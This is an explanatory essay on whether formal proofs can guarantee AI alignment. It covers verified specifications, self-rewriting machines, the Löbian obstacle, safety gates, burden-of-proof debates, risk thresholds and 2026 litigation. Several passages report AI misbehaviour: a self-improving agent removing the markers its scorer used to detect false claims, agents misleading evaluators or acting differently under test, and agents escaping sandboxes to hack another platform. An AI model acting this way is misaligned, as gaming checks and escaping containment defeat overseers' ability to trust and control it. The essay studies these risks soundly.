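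*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a second use for compact proofs: grading explanations of how a network works. A more accurate explanation should lead to a better guarantee for the same amount of computing. The specification in the experiment, to pick the largest of four numbers, was also unusually easy because everyone agrees on the right answer.

### When proofs become cheap

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hardest parts of their plan were writing code that meets a specification and proving that it does. They hoped AI would soon do both. AI has since made dramatic progress in mathematics. In 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and proved a weaker version of Goldbach's conjecture, both with proofs that a computer can check. If AI can also prove facts about software cheaply, verified programs could become common where they were once too expensive.

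Some proofs will remain out of reach, because a network without helpful structure may have no short proof of safety for an AI to find. The more general difficulty is that, unlike a famous open problem, "this machine will do no harm" doesn't come with an exact statement of what to prove. Ammann expects that as proof search improves, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

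A powerful prover can make a bad specification more dangerous. If the tank's owner asks for a controller that provably never overfills the tank, an AI may return one that never opens the valve. Mistakes in the world model are worse still if they make it contradictory, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Suppose the model includes the assumptions that the valve never delivers more than 50 litres a minute and that it sometimes delivers 80. An AI that noticed this could prove that any controller was safe, and a proof checker would accept the proof.

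AI can help to find such mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to criticise specifications and to produce cases where two versions of a specification give different results. It could show the tank's owner the controller that never opens the valve, and she would probably realise that the specification should also require some water. This works well when people can recognise a bad outcome when they see it, but less well when they don't understand the outcome or when an untrustworthy AI chooses which cases to show them.

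AI can also write world models and compare them with existing data, but a proof can't supply missing data. For example, someone has to observe valves to find out how often they stick. For an advanced AI in the open world, the data would have to cover how people, institutions and other machines respond to it, including responses that nobody has seen before.

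## Guarantees for a machine that keeps learning or rewrites itself

A proof of safety covers only the machine it describes, and a machine that learns may soon differ from that description. Suppose a thermostat's whole program is "on below T", and it is aligned if T is between 18 and 22. On Monday T is 20, and an inspector proves the thermostat aligned. By Friday it has learned from its owner's habits and raised T to 24. The proof is still correct for the thermostat as it was on Monday, but it doesn't cover the one now running, which is no longer aligned.

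A better proof would cover the learning too. If the program always keeps T between 18 and 22, inclusive, every later version is aligned, whatever the owner does. Programmers call such a condition an invariant, meaning that it holds at the start and no permitted change can break it. Proving the persistence claim for an advanced machine would probably require an invariant strict enough to keep the machine aligned but loose enough to let it improve.

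### Learning, retraining and rewriting

The thermostat learns by changing a stored number, but its program stays fixed and determines in advance which numbers are possible. A single proof can therefore cover them all. The proof about the water tank also covered every later state of its controller.

Retraining is harder to cover with a guarantee. Developers run a training program on new data and get a network with new weights. In principle they could prove that the training program produces an aligned network from any data it might receive, but nobody knows how to do this for a language model. They therefore have to check each new network separately, and results from earlier networks are at best evidence of how the new one will behave.

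A machine that rewrites its own code can change even more. It could delete the line that limits T, or alter the program that is supposed to check its changes. Any guarantee therefore has to cover how the machine approves a rewrite.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and a list of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what its makers know about the environment, and a utility function that scores outcomes. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now leads to higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

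"Leaving the code alone" includes continuing to search, so the machine doesn't automatically adopt the first improvement it finds. Suppose it has 1,000 hours left and earns one point an hour. One rewrite would double its earnings but delete the searcher, for a total of 2,000 points. If five more hours of searching would turn up a rewrite that triples its earnings, waiting earns 5 + 995 × 3, or 2,990 points. The machine can't prove that the first rewrite is better than waiting, because it isn't, so it keeps searching.

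This design also gives the machine some protection against losing its purpose. It judges every rewrite by its current utility function, so it would adopt a different utility function only if the change scored well under the current one. The utility function is the specification here, though, and as with the tank, the proofs can't make up for flaws in it.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it lacks time and memory. He thinks this shouldn't worry us, since humans "cannot do much either" without a proof. That seems too quick, because people adopt most improvements after trying them out, and very few come with a proof.

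### Trusting a successor

A machine that acts only on proofs has a particular difficulty with building a successor that does the same. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, called it the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic. For any statement φ, Löb's theorem says:

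if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

In other words, T can prove that a proof of φ would be reliable only if it can already prove φ. The theorem follows from another of Gödel's results, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and add to T the axiom that φ is false. The enlarged system then proves that T doesn't prove φ. This is equivalent to proving that the new axiom doesn't contradict T, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. It must therefore be inconsistent, which means T already proves φ.

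Now suppose that controller A runs the water tank and wants to install a cleverer controller, B. The obstacle arises as follows:

1. A does something only if it can prove in T that doing it is safe. B will follow the same rule, using the same T.
2. Because B is cleverer, A can't predict what B will do. It knows only that T will prove each of B's actions safe.
3. To approve B on this basis, A must prove in T that whenever T proves an action safe, the action really is safe.
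4. If T proves this for all actions, it proves it for each one. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that each action is safe, including opening the valve on a full tank.
5. A sound system can't prove that. So if T is sound, A can't approve B.

By this reasoning, A can't even approve an exact copy of itself. The Gödel machine seems to face the same difficulty whenever the value of a rewrite depends on trusting proofs that the new version hasn't found yet.

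The obstacle doesn't make B dangerous, though. An engineer who accepts that T is sound can see that every controller in such a chain will act safely, because each acts only on proofs in T. A can't prove this within T, so it rejects safe successors.

A can still approve B if B uses T and A uses a stronger system, consisting of T plus the axiom that T is sound. But B's own successor must then use something weaker than T, and a series of machines that starts with a hundred such axioms has none left after a hundred generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid running out, but regarded the underlying puzzle as only partly solved. Some systems that let a machine trust its successors completely also let it put off a task forever, because each version can prove that a later one will do it.

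Alternatively, A can look for something in B's code that makes B's proofs irrelevant. If B's last instruction closes the valve whenever the gauge shows more than 900 litres, A can prove from the code that B won't overfill the tank, however B reasons. This works only if every successor keeps that instruction and A knows in advance which instruction is enough.

A third approach replaces proof with probability. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) used this idea to study when an agent that maximises its expected score would want to alter its own later choices. If the agent starts by choosing a single plan that covers every possible situation, and its score depends only on what it does and not on how it thinks, it never expects a higher score from altering those choices.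 But such an agent has already made all of its later self's decisions, so the result hardly involves trust.

An agent that decides case by case may have reason to alter itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and someone wipes its memory of the first press before the second. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5 and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent expects its other press to be red, it will press red both times, so it would gain by altering itself to always press green. Demski and colleagues prove their theorem for this kind of agent by assuming that such situations don't arise. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and look for weaker ones. Even a perfect theorem of this kind would show only that the agent has no reason to change itself, which is reassuring if it was aligned to begin with.

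### Predicting whether a change preserves safety

Gumbau Mezquita asks whether anybody, inside the machine or outside it, could tell in advance that a rewrite will leave it safe. He represents self-modification as a rule that takes the program of each version and produces the program of the next. His theorem says that, under three conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next step preserves its status, so that a safe program stays safe and an unsafe one stays unsafe:

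- what the next version does depends only on what the present one does, and not on how its code is written;
- a program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and is still unsafe after the change;
- the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe.

The proof applies Rice's theorem, because whether a program keeps its status after the change is itself a non-trivial property of the program's behaviour.

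The theorem is correct, but Gumbau Mezquita also infers that knowing a machine is safe today doesn't let an algorithm decide whether it will be safe tomorrow. His own example contradicts this. In it, a program is safe if it answers every input, and each change deletes every answer except the one to input 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so anyone who knows that today's version is safe also knows that the change will make it unsafe. The undecidable question is whether today's version is safe.

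For other rules, the inference does hold. Suppose a machine is safe if it answers 0 to the input 0, and the next version will be safe only if the present version ever answers the input 1. The present version could run any computation before answering that input, so predicting the next version's safety would require solving the halting problem, even if we know the present version is safe.

But designers can choose the rule by which a machine changes. Suppose a checker installs a new version only if it comes with a proof that the version keeps a chosen invariant, and otherwise leaves the old one running. If the first version has the invariant and the proof system is sound, every later version has it too. The checker only has to recognise a valid proof, not decide whether an arbitrary change is safe, and it can reject many safe changes that lack a proof without weakening the guarantee. If the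 invariant guarantees safety, this process never makes a safe machine unsafe, so the theorem's third condition fails.

Gumbau Mezquita grants that his theorem doesn't apply when designers restrict the machine to a small set of permitted changes, though this somewhat limits its ability to improve. He is more doubtful about relying on proofs, because he thinks nothing guarantees in general that checking each new version will give a correct result. He seems to confuse never receiving a proof, which can happen with a sound checker, with accepting a false one, which can't.

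He raises a similar worry about using AIs to supervise AIs. He argues that any supervisor able to judge a general AI would have to be a general, self-modifying AI itself, and would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. A proof checker avoids this regress because the AI under inspection has to find the proof, so the checker can be a few hundred lines of code that never change. He also argues that the old version must stay in charge, or the machine must pause, until the check is finished. Otherwise the new version would be acting before anyone knows whether it is safe.

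He concludes that only a machine whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, and that such a machine is no longer general. The tank is a counterexample to the first part. Its controller can run any program, including one that keeps learning and rewriting itself, as long as a fixed circuit between the controller and the valve keeps the valve closed whenever the gauge shows more than 900. The controller's behaviour may never stop changing, but the earlier proof still shows that the tank won't overflow. The second part follows from his definition of a general machine as one that can modify itself without restriction. Under that definition, a machine with a protected invariant is "narrow" however many subjects it masters.

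The tank is an easy case because a gauge can detect the danger. Nobody knows of a circuit that blocks manipulation and lets honest advice through. The circuit must also survive whatever the machine does to it, including any slow changes in its parts like those Landry and Ellen predict. These are strong reasons to doubt that anyone can find a suitable invariant for an advanced AI, but they don't come from Gumbau Mezquita's theorem.

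### Sorting changes into safe and unsafe

If proofs are too hard to find, a developer could train a classifier to predict whether each proposed change is safe. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, examines what happens when such a gate has to judge an endless series of changes. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth change if it is unsafe, and aₙ the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens wants the δₙ to have a finite sum, so that the total risk is bounded, and the aₙ to have an infinite sum, so that the machine never stops improving. He proves that

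aₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β,

where C and β depend on how alike safe and unsafe changes look to the gate, and β is less than 1.

Suppose the gate relies on one measurement whose values follow one bell curve for safe changes and another for unsafe ones, with averages one standard deviation apart. C can then be 2.72 and β two-thirds. To accept only one unsafe change in a million, the gate must reject more than 99.97% of the safe ones. If the developer lets δₙ fall as 1/n², the acceptance probabilities for safe changes add up to less than ten, however long the machine runs.

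The impossibility result requires safe and unsafe changes to overlap, so that any set of measurements with some chance of coming from a safe change also has some chance of coming from an unsafe one. The overlap can't be too slight, and the basic version of the theorem assumes that it stays the same over time. The risk must also fall at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p greater than 1. Scrivens acknowledges that if the risk falls more slowly, for example as 1/(n ln² n), the best classifier may meet both demands.

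He therefore also calculates a ceiling for a fixed number of changes, which holds however the risk is spread among them. His example has a million changes and a total risk budget of 1, or one in a million for each change. With the same two bell curves, the best possible classifier accepts about 87 improvements, even if every proposed change is safe. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a gate that demands proofs.

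That second figure assumes the gate can find proofs for half of the safe changes, which nobody has shown for any advanced AI. The first figure depends heavily on how far apart the curves are. If their averages were five standard deviations apart, the same formula would allow about 600,000 improvements. A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), reports separations of only 0.06 to 0.09 in three simulated robots, which would allow fewer than two improvements. All eighteen classifiers that Scrivens tried on another simulated robot failed to meet the two demands.

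His alternative to a classifier starts with a verified machine. Suppose a robot always stays at least a distance m from every obstacle, and changing its weights by d shifts its path by at most L × d. Any change smaller than m/L then leaves it clear of the obstacles, so the gate only has to measure the size of the change.

But this gate is also a classifier, since it sorts changes into accepted and rejected. It succeeds because the changes close to the original weights are all safe. The overlap condition is therefore false for a gate that reads all the weights. The theorem limits gates whose measurements don't fully separate safe changes from unsafe ones, much as black-box tests can fail to distinguish machines that we could tell apart by reading their code.

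Even if this gate keeps accepting changes forever, the machine may not keep improving, because every accepted change stays close to the original machine. In one experiment, Scrivens improved a robot's performance by 2.95%, which used up 95% of the permitted distance. To go further, someone has to verify the new machine and measure distance from it, which requires the demanding check that the gate was meant to avoid.

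Scrivens tested the method on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, by adding 147,456 adjustable weights. A changed model counted as safe if its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its level after training. All 50 changed models inside the permitted region were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 outside it, so the gate accepted about 35% of the safe changes.

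This is weak evidence about alignment, because a model that predicts text well can still give dangerous advice. It is also a weak test of the formula. Scrivens estimated L from samples and multiplied it by five for caution. His figures for m and L give a permitted distance of about 97, but he capped it at 2.5, so the cap rather than the formula determined which changes were accepted.

In the companion paper, Scrivens applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion weights. Over 200 training steps, he moved the centre of the permitted region 42 times and detected no violations. A gate can preserve only the property that someone checks at each new centre, and when Scrivens used a stricter check, with 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack, he found 20 violations that the simpler check couldn't detect.

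### From proof to testing

The best-known recent systems that rewrite themselves no longer rely on proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine, built by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a machine that rewrites its own code, but it selects the rewrites by trying them out. Its developers considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. The machine is a coding agent, a program that calls a language model to solve programming tasks, and it improves the code around the model. *Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes such systems from those that improve the model itself.

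At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive, has it propose a change to its own code, and scores the new version on a benchmark. New versions that still work go into the archive, even if they score worse than their parents, because a poor version can have good descendants. The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) reports a similar rise, from 17% to 53%, on a sample of such problems. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reduces systems like these to a loop of changing something, scoring the result and keeping it if the score is better.

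These results show that a machine can improve itself without proving anything. But a benchmark score measures only skill at the benchmark's tasks, so it doesn't show whether the new version still has the old one's purpose.

A developer could test every version for safety, but the number of tests needed grows quickly. If each version does the same amount of work, the total number of failures stays bounded only if the failure rate falls fast enough from version to version, for instance as 1/n² for version n. By the rule of three, version n would then have to pass about 3n² tests without a failure, or three million for the thousandth version alone.

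Even a growing set of tests can miss the same kind of fault every time. Gumbau Mezquita describes a series of machines in which version t behaves well on inputs 0 to t and badly on all later ones. If the testers add one input for each version, every version gets a perfect score but is unsafe. Nobody would build this series by accident, but selecting for high scores can favour machines that exploit gaps in a test. Zhang and colleagues asked their system to reduce how often agents falsely claimed to have used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false claims. Jaiswal warns in *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI* (2026) that agents in self-improvement loops may learn to mislead their evaluators.

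An agent's benchmark score also doesn't reliably predict how good its descendants will be. A group that included Schmidhuber reported this in late 2025 when they presented a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which selects agents to develop based on the scores of the descendants they already have. This helps to find better coding agents, but it only works once some descendants exist, which is too late if one of them could do serious harm.

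Developers could still combine testing with proof. Schmidhuber required a proof that each change was useful, which is often the hardest thing to prove. To preserve safety, a machine only needs to prove that a change keeps the invariant, and it can test whether the change is useful. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in a sandbox, which works a little like the circuit on the tank's valve. As long as the sandbox holds, an agent can rewrite all of its own code without gaining access to anything outside.

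## Who has to prove what, and to what standard

Nobody has proved that an advanced machine would stay aligned while it learns, or that it wouldn't. Each side often says the other has the burden of proof. That phrase can mean two things. In an argument, whoever makes a claim has to support it. In a decision, whoever wants to take a risk may have to show beforehand that the risk is small enough.

For example, suppose two people find an unfamiliar mushroom. One says it is edible and the other says it is poisonous, but neither has evidence, so neither has won the argument. If one wants to serve it to guests, though, she needs evidence that it is edible, and the other can object without proving that it is poisonous.

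### When neither side has a proof

The lack of a proof on one side doesn't prove the other side right. In 1800, mathematicians had neither a proof nor a counterexample for two similar claims about sums of powers, one by Pierre de Fermat and one by Leonhard Euler. They eventually refuted Euler's claim in 1966 and proved Fermat's in the 1990s.

Researchers' failure to find a method for alignment is some evidence that none exists. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is solvable, and that if a method exists, researchers had a 20% chance of finding it by now. Their failure should lower her confidence that alignment is solvable to about 44%. But researchers have also failed to prove that alignment is impossible. If it is impossible and they had a 20% chance of proving so by now, the two failures cancel out and her confidence should return to 50%.

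Yampolskiy (2020) complained in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that safety researchers assume the control problem is solvable although nobody has rigorously shown that it is. He said computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they invest in solving it. He is right that people who call alignment solvable should support the claim. But the usual way to show that a problem is solvable is to solve it, and researchers often start without knowing whether they can. Yampolskiy must also support his own conclusion that the problem is unsolvable, and his argument does so only if "solving" it means achieving complete safety.

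Ellen takes a similar view. When a commenter predicted that an aligned AI could design a successor that would remain uncorrupted until the end of the universe, Ellen replied that the burden of proof was on the commenter. This seems fair, but Ellen's claim that general AI would necessarily cause human extinction needs just as much support. Ellen also suggested that the funder Open Philanthropy, which had bet tens of millions of dollars on research that assumes a solution exists, should hedge by spending a few million on studying whether alignment is impossible. That could be worthwhile whoever has the burden of proof.

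*Taming the Fire of Intelligence* places the burden on developers for a different reason. Kuhn claims that they can't guarantee an AI's safety without showing that it won't run arbitrary programs. But modern spreadsheet software can also carry out any computation, given enough memory, and nobody demands such a proof from its makers. The difference is that a faulty spreadsheet is very unlikely to kill everyone. The burden on AI developers therefore comes mainly from the stakes, and the halting problem adds little. Kuhn seems to rely on the stakes too, since he told a commenter that people should err on the side of caution when they don't know what an AI is pursuing.

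Others think impossibility is the bolder claim, because it covers every method anyone could invent. Yudkowsky made this point in 2008, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has made it too. It is a good reason to doubt a sweeping claim of impossibility, but people can oppose building advanced AI without making one. Yudkowsky opposes it in *AGI Ruin* while denying that alignment is impossible in principle.

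Paul Christiano hopes research will settle the matter one way or the other. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he said he thinks many algorithmic problems are either solvable within a century or provably impossible. If someone generated such problems at random, he said, many would be impossible, many of the rest would take a year to solve, and many of those left would take ten or a hundred years. He mentioned factoring large numbers as an exception, because researchers have worked on it for a long time and made only gradual progress.

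This pattern is encouraging for a precisely stated version of alignment, since years of work might produce either a method or a clear reason why none exists. But P versus NP is precisely stated, and after 55 years nobody has found a fast method for 3-SAT or proved that there isn't one. Christiano also said that cleanly stated problems are more likely to be impossible than messy ones. He wouldn't necessarily find it damning if no method could align every AI perfectly, because people might still be able to align them almost all the time.

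He does think a convincing argument for impossibility would change what people do. Most people don't want to build an unaligned AI, but they may risk it if they think they can fix problems as they arise. A strong argument that trial and error will fail could stop them, if a broad group of people found it convincing. The blog post *What would we do if alignment were futile?* adds that a false alarm would do a lot of harm, and that the reasoning should be as easy as possible for smart outsiders to check.

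### How the stakes set the standard

In a decision, the strength of evidence needed depends on what people could gain or lose. Suppose that success would gain 1 unit, failure would cost 1,000 units, and doing nothing would leave things as they are. If the chance of failure is p, the average result of acting is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 1,000 = 1 − 1,001p.

This is positive only if p is below 1 in 1,001. Someone who is 99% sure of success should therefore not act, because a 1% chance of failure is about ten times too high. More generally, if failure loses L times as much as success gains, the chance of failure must be below 1/(L + 1).

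| Cost of failure, compared with the gain from success | Act only if the chance of failure is below |
|---|---|
| The same | 1 in 2 |
| 10 times as large | 1 in 11 |
| 1,000 times as large | 1 in 1,001 |
| 1 million times as large | About 1 in a million |

Courts roughly follow this pattern. In most civil cases, mistakes in either direction are about equally bad, so the plaintiff only has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. For criminal cases, the eighteenth-century judge William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the chance of innocence is below 1 in 11.

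Every course of action, including never building advanced AI, leaves some chance of human extinction from a pandemic or an asteroid. Some people consider extinction infinitely bad, which would reduce the acceptable chance of failure to zero, but no option meets that standard. To choose between the options, people have to compare how much each one changes the risk.

The calculation so far assumes that the choice is between acting now and never acting, but people can also wait. Suppose the chance of failure is 1 in 2,000, so acting now is worth about 0.5 units. If waiting a year would forfeit 5% of the gain but halve the chance of failure, waiting would be the better choice, worth about 0.7 units.

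Waiting has other drawbacks, though. If it adds a one-in-1,000 chance that a less careful competitor causes the same disaster during that year, the expected loss is about 1 unit, and acting now is better. The competitor can make the same calculation, so each developer may rush because of the other, even though both would prefer to wait. An agreement binding both would remove this reason to hurry.

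Waiting for a safer machine makes sense only if research can reduce the risk. If alignment is unattainable, a delay just postpones the choice between building a misaligned machine and never building one. A proof of impossibility could therefore be very useful, though people can object to a dangerous project without one.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, as physicists planned the atomic bomb, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an explosion could start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the air and burn up the atmosphere. Early calculations by Hans Bethe convinced the physicists that this was extremely unlikely. A fuller analysis by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), came a year after the first test.

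"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) compared the energy that reacting nitrogen nuclei would add to a region of hot air with the energy the region would lose as radiation. If the losses are always larger, the air cools and the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so the paper assumed a rate far higher than seemed likely. The losses were still larger at every temperature, but in the worst case by a factor of only about 1.6. The paper concluded that a spreading reaction was unlikely, but recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

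Physicists could do the calculation because the disaster had an exact physical condition. Keeping a self-sufficient machine aligned has a similar condition, which is that corrections must shrink errors faster than the errors grow. But physicists could put a pessimistic limit on how readily nitrogen reacts, and nobody knows how to put one on the growth of errors in an advanced machine. Unlike air, a machine might also behave differently when someone is testing it.

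Even careful calculations can be wrong. In 1954, the American bomb test Castle Bravo was about 2.5 times as powerful as its designers had predicted, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. That error was larger than the ignition calculation's safety factor of 1.6, though the ignition calculation was deliberately pessimistic, while the Castle Bravo prediction was a best guess.

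The possibility of such errors limits how much safety a calculation or proof can establish. Suppose an argument implies that a disaster is impossible, but one in 1,000 arguments of this quality contains a serious mistake, and the chance of disaster is 1% when it does. The overall chance of disaster is then one in 100,000. To reduce it, people have to check the argument or find an independent one.

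The physicists may also have had a numerical standard. In 1959, the novelist Pearl S. Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, had told her he would have stopped it if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive during the project, so a three-in-a-million risk meant about 7,000 expected deaths. By the formula above, accepting that risk makes sense if destroying the Earth would be no more than about 333,000 times as bad as the bomb would be good.

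### A prize for proving alignment impossible

In the 2023 post *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, a blogger called jeffs used the ignition story to argue for a $10 million prize for proving that alignment is impossible. jeffs imagined that the bomb would have burned up the atmosphere, but that the physicists never did the calculation. A proof, jeffs argued, would make governments much more willing to restrain AI companies. If nobody can prove it, the prize costs nothing. The organisation offering the money would first have to define "alignment" and "AGI".

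The analogy is weaker than it looks. In the story, the calculation shows that a bomb of this kind will certainly kill everyone by igniting the atmosphere. When commenters asked what the proof about AI should establish, jeffs said it should show that nobody could *guarantee* that humans would stay in control of increasingly intelligent machines. A machine without that guarantee may still be safe, so such a proof would not show that disaster is certain.

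One commenter argued that a theorem like Turing's shows that no method can check every program, but people need only one aligned AI. To rule that out, someone would have to prove that nobody can ever verify *any* capable and aligned machine. Even then, a developer might be 99.9% confident in its machine and launch it without a proof. The commenter added that if jeffs could convince the world never to launch an AGI without a proof of alignment, the political battle would already be mostly won.

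Another commenter thought the decision didn't require a proof. They argued that people shouldn't start the reaction because they don't know how to contain it, whether containment is impossible or merely unsolved. jeffs replied that a proof would be much more persuasive than saying the problem is "very hard", and imagined a senator using it to question a chief executive. The commenter pointed out that the chief executive could say the proof's assumptions didn't apply to the company's machine. This is a serious problem for the proposal, since many existing impossibility theorems have assumptions that developers could avoid.

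A proof might also fail to change anyone's mind. One reader recalled how economists responded when Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that, under certain conditions, a set of prices exists at which supply equals demand in every market at once. Some thought the conditions were so unrealistic that the theorem was a reason to distrust markets, while others took the theorem as support for markets.

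Some commenters wanted the prize to also reward a proof that alignment is possible, since prizes for famous mathematical problems normally accept either a proof or a disproof. jeffs agreed, but worried that a proof of possibility could create a false sense of security. That worry seems justified, because even a valid existence proof like Roko's lookup table wouldn't help anyone build an aligned machine. The prize could still help both sides if it made people agree on a precise alignment property and a precise class of machines.

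### Safety cases and numerical targets

Some industries already make the builder show that a system is safe. In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. After an inquiry, Britain began to require the operator of every offshore installation to submit a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The regulator looks for flaws in the operator's argument.

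"Safe enough" can be defined as a number. For large passenger aircraft, regulators want any failure that could cause a catastrophic crash to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this limit from past accidents. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and system failures had caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind and allowed each a hundredth of that rate, which is one in a billion.

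American regulators aim for each nuclear reactor to have at most one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of operation. If the world's 400 or so reactors all just met this target, such an accident would happen somewhere about every 25 years. The target can be much less strict than the one for aircraft because a damaged core doesn't necessarily release much radiation. Regulators set a stricter target for large releases.

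These numbers are hard to transfer to AI. Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a valve fails, and combine the estimates in a model of the whole system. They can't do this for software, because its faults are mistakes in design. Even aviation regulators ask for evidence of rigorous development and testing, rather than proof that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. An AI developer that adopted the aircraft target would need about three billion hours of failure-free testing to support it statistically, according to the rule of three. The result still wouldn't cover a machine that behaves differently during tests.

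An AI safety case could use other kinds of argument, which Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted into four types in 2024: that the machine can't cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it from causing one, that it wouldn't cause one even if it could, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The argument from inability is the easiest to test, but it no longer holds once machines become capable enough. The argument that the machine wouldn't cause one depends on evidence about its goals, which is much harder to get.

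### What the law requires now

The law on advanced AI generally requires less than this. Swenson reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) that Congress has stopped short of regulating the technology, and that President Trump has encouraged companies to police themselves on safety, though he is open to more guardrails. Swenson adds that the situation may change now that the Democrats have won back control of Congress.

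In 2025, California passed a law that makes the largest developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. A risk counts as catastrophic if, for example, a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The European Union's AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Both laws put some of the burden on developers, but neither sets a maximum probability of catastrophe or requires a proof of alignment before training begins.

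The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, would shift the burden much further. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Its signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of neural networks. If governments could enforce the ban on everyone, a developer that waited wouldn't lose out to a competitor.

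The statement calls for consensus rather than proof, so scientists could weigh tests, proofs and monitoring together. But it doesn't specify how safe superintelligence would have to be. Scientists might meet a standard of negligible risk without a mathematical guarantee, but a standard of certainty would make the ban permanent, because every argument about a physical machine depends on premises that could be wrong.

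### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want a judge to bar these developers from building or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into such systems.

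Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which all four groups filed, relies on a California law against unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves recursively. No court had ruled on the case by 13 November, and no defendant had filed a response.

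The plaintiffs argue that the companies don't fully understand their systems and have no reliable way to control them. They cite an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents escaped from their supposedly protected environments at OpenAI and hacked into another company's platform. This argument concerns developers' current methods, so the plaintiffs don't need to show that alignment is impossible. They want developers to carry the burden of proof, but in a California civil case the plaintiff normally has to prove her claims, so uncertainty about whether the systems are safe may help the defendants.

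### What developers say about the odds

Developers have said that alignment might be unsolvable, but they rarely give a probability. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic described a pessimistic scenario in which AI safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI. It said its role would then be to provide evidence of this and warn others. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger gives substantial weight to the possibility that alignment is very hard, perhaps close to P versus NP in difficulty.

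The estimates that executives do give are mostly about bad outcomes in general. The complaint cites a 2025 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is about a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly". That could happen even if alignment is solvable, because people could misuse an aligned machine or fail to align one in time, so his figure isn't an estimate of the chance that alignment is unsolvable.

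If the alternative were a world without advanced AI, a 25% risk of disaster would be worth taking only if disaster would be less than three times as bad as success would be good. A developer can reply that others would build the technology anyway. If the chance of disaster is 30% without a careful developer and 25% with one, that developer makes the world safer by taking part. But every developer can make this argument, and each needs evidence that its own work lowers the risk and doesn't just speed up the race. Even if each developer is right to take part while the others continue, all of them might do better to stop together.

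A developer's own incentives may also be too weak. Suppose success would earn a company 1 unit and failure would cost the world 1,000, but the company can lose only the 10 units it owns. If it considers only its own money, it will accept any risk of failure below 1 in 11. If it counted the world's full loss, the limit would be 1 in 1,001. Governments often deal with this problem by requiring companies to insure against the harm they might cause. But in a November 2026 filing quoted in the complaint, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.
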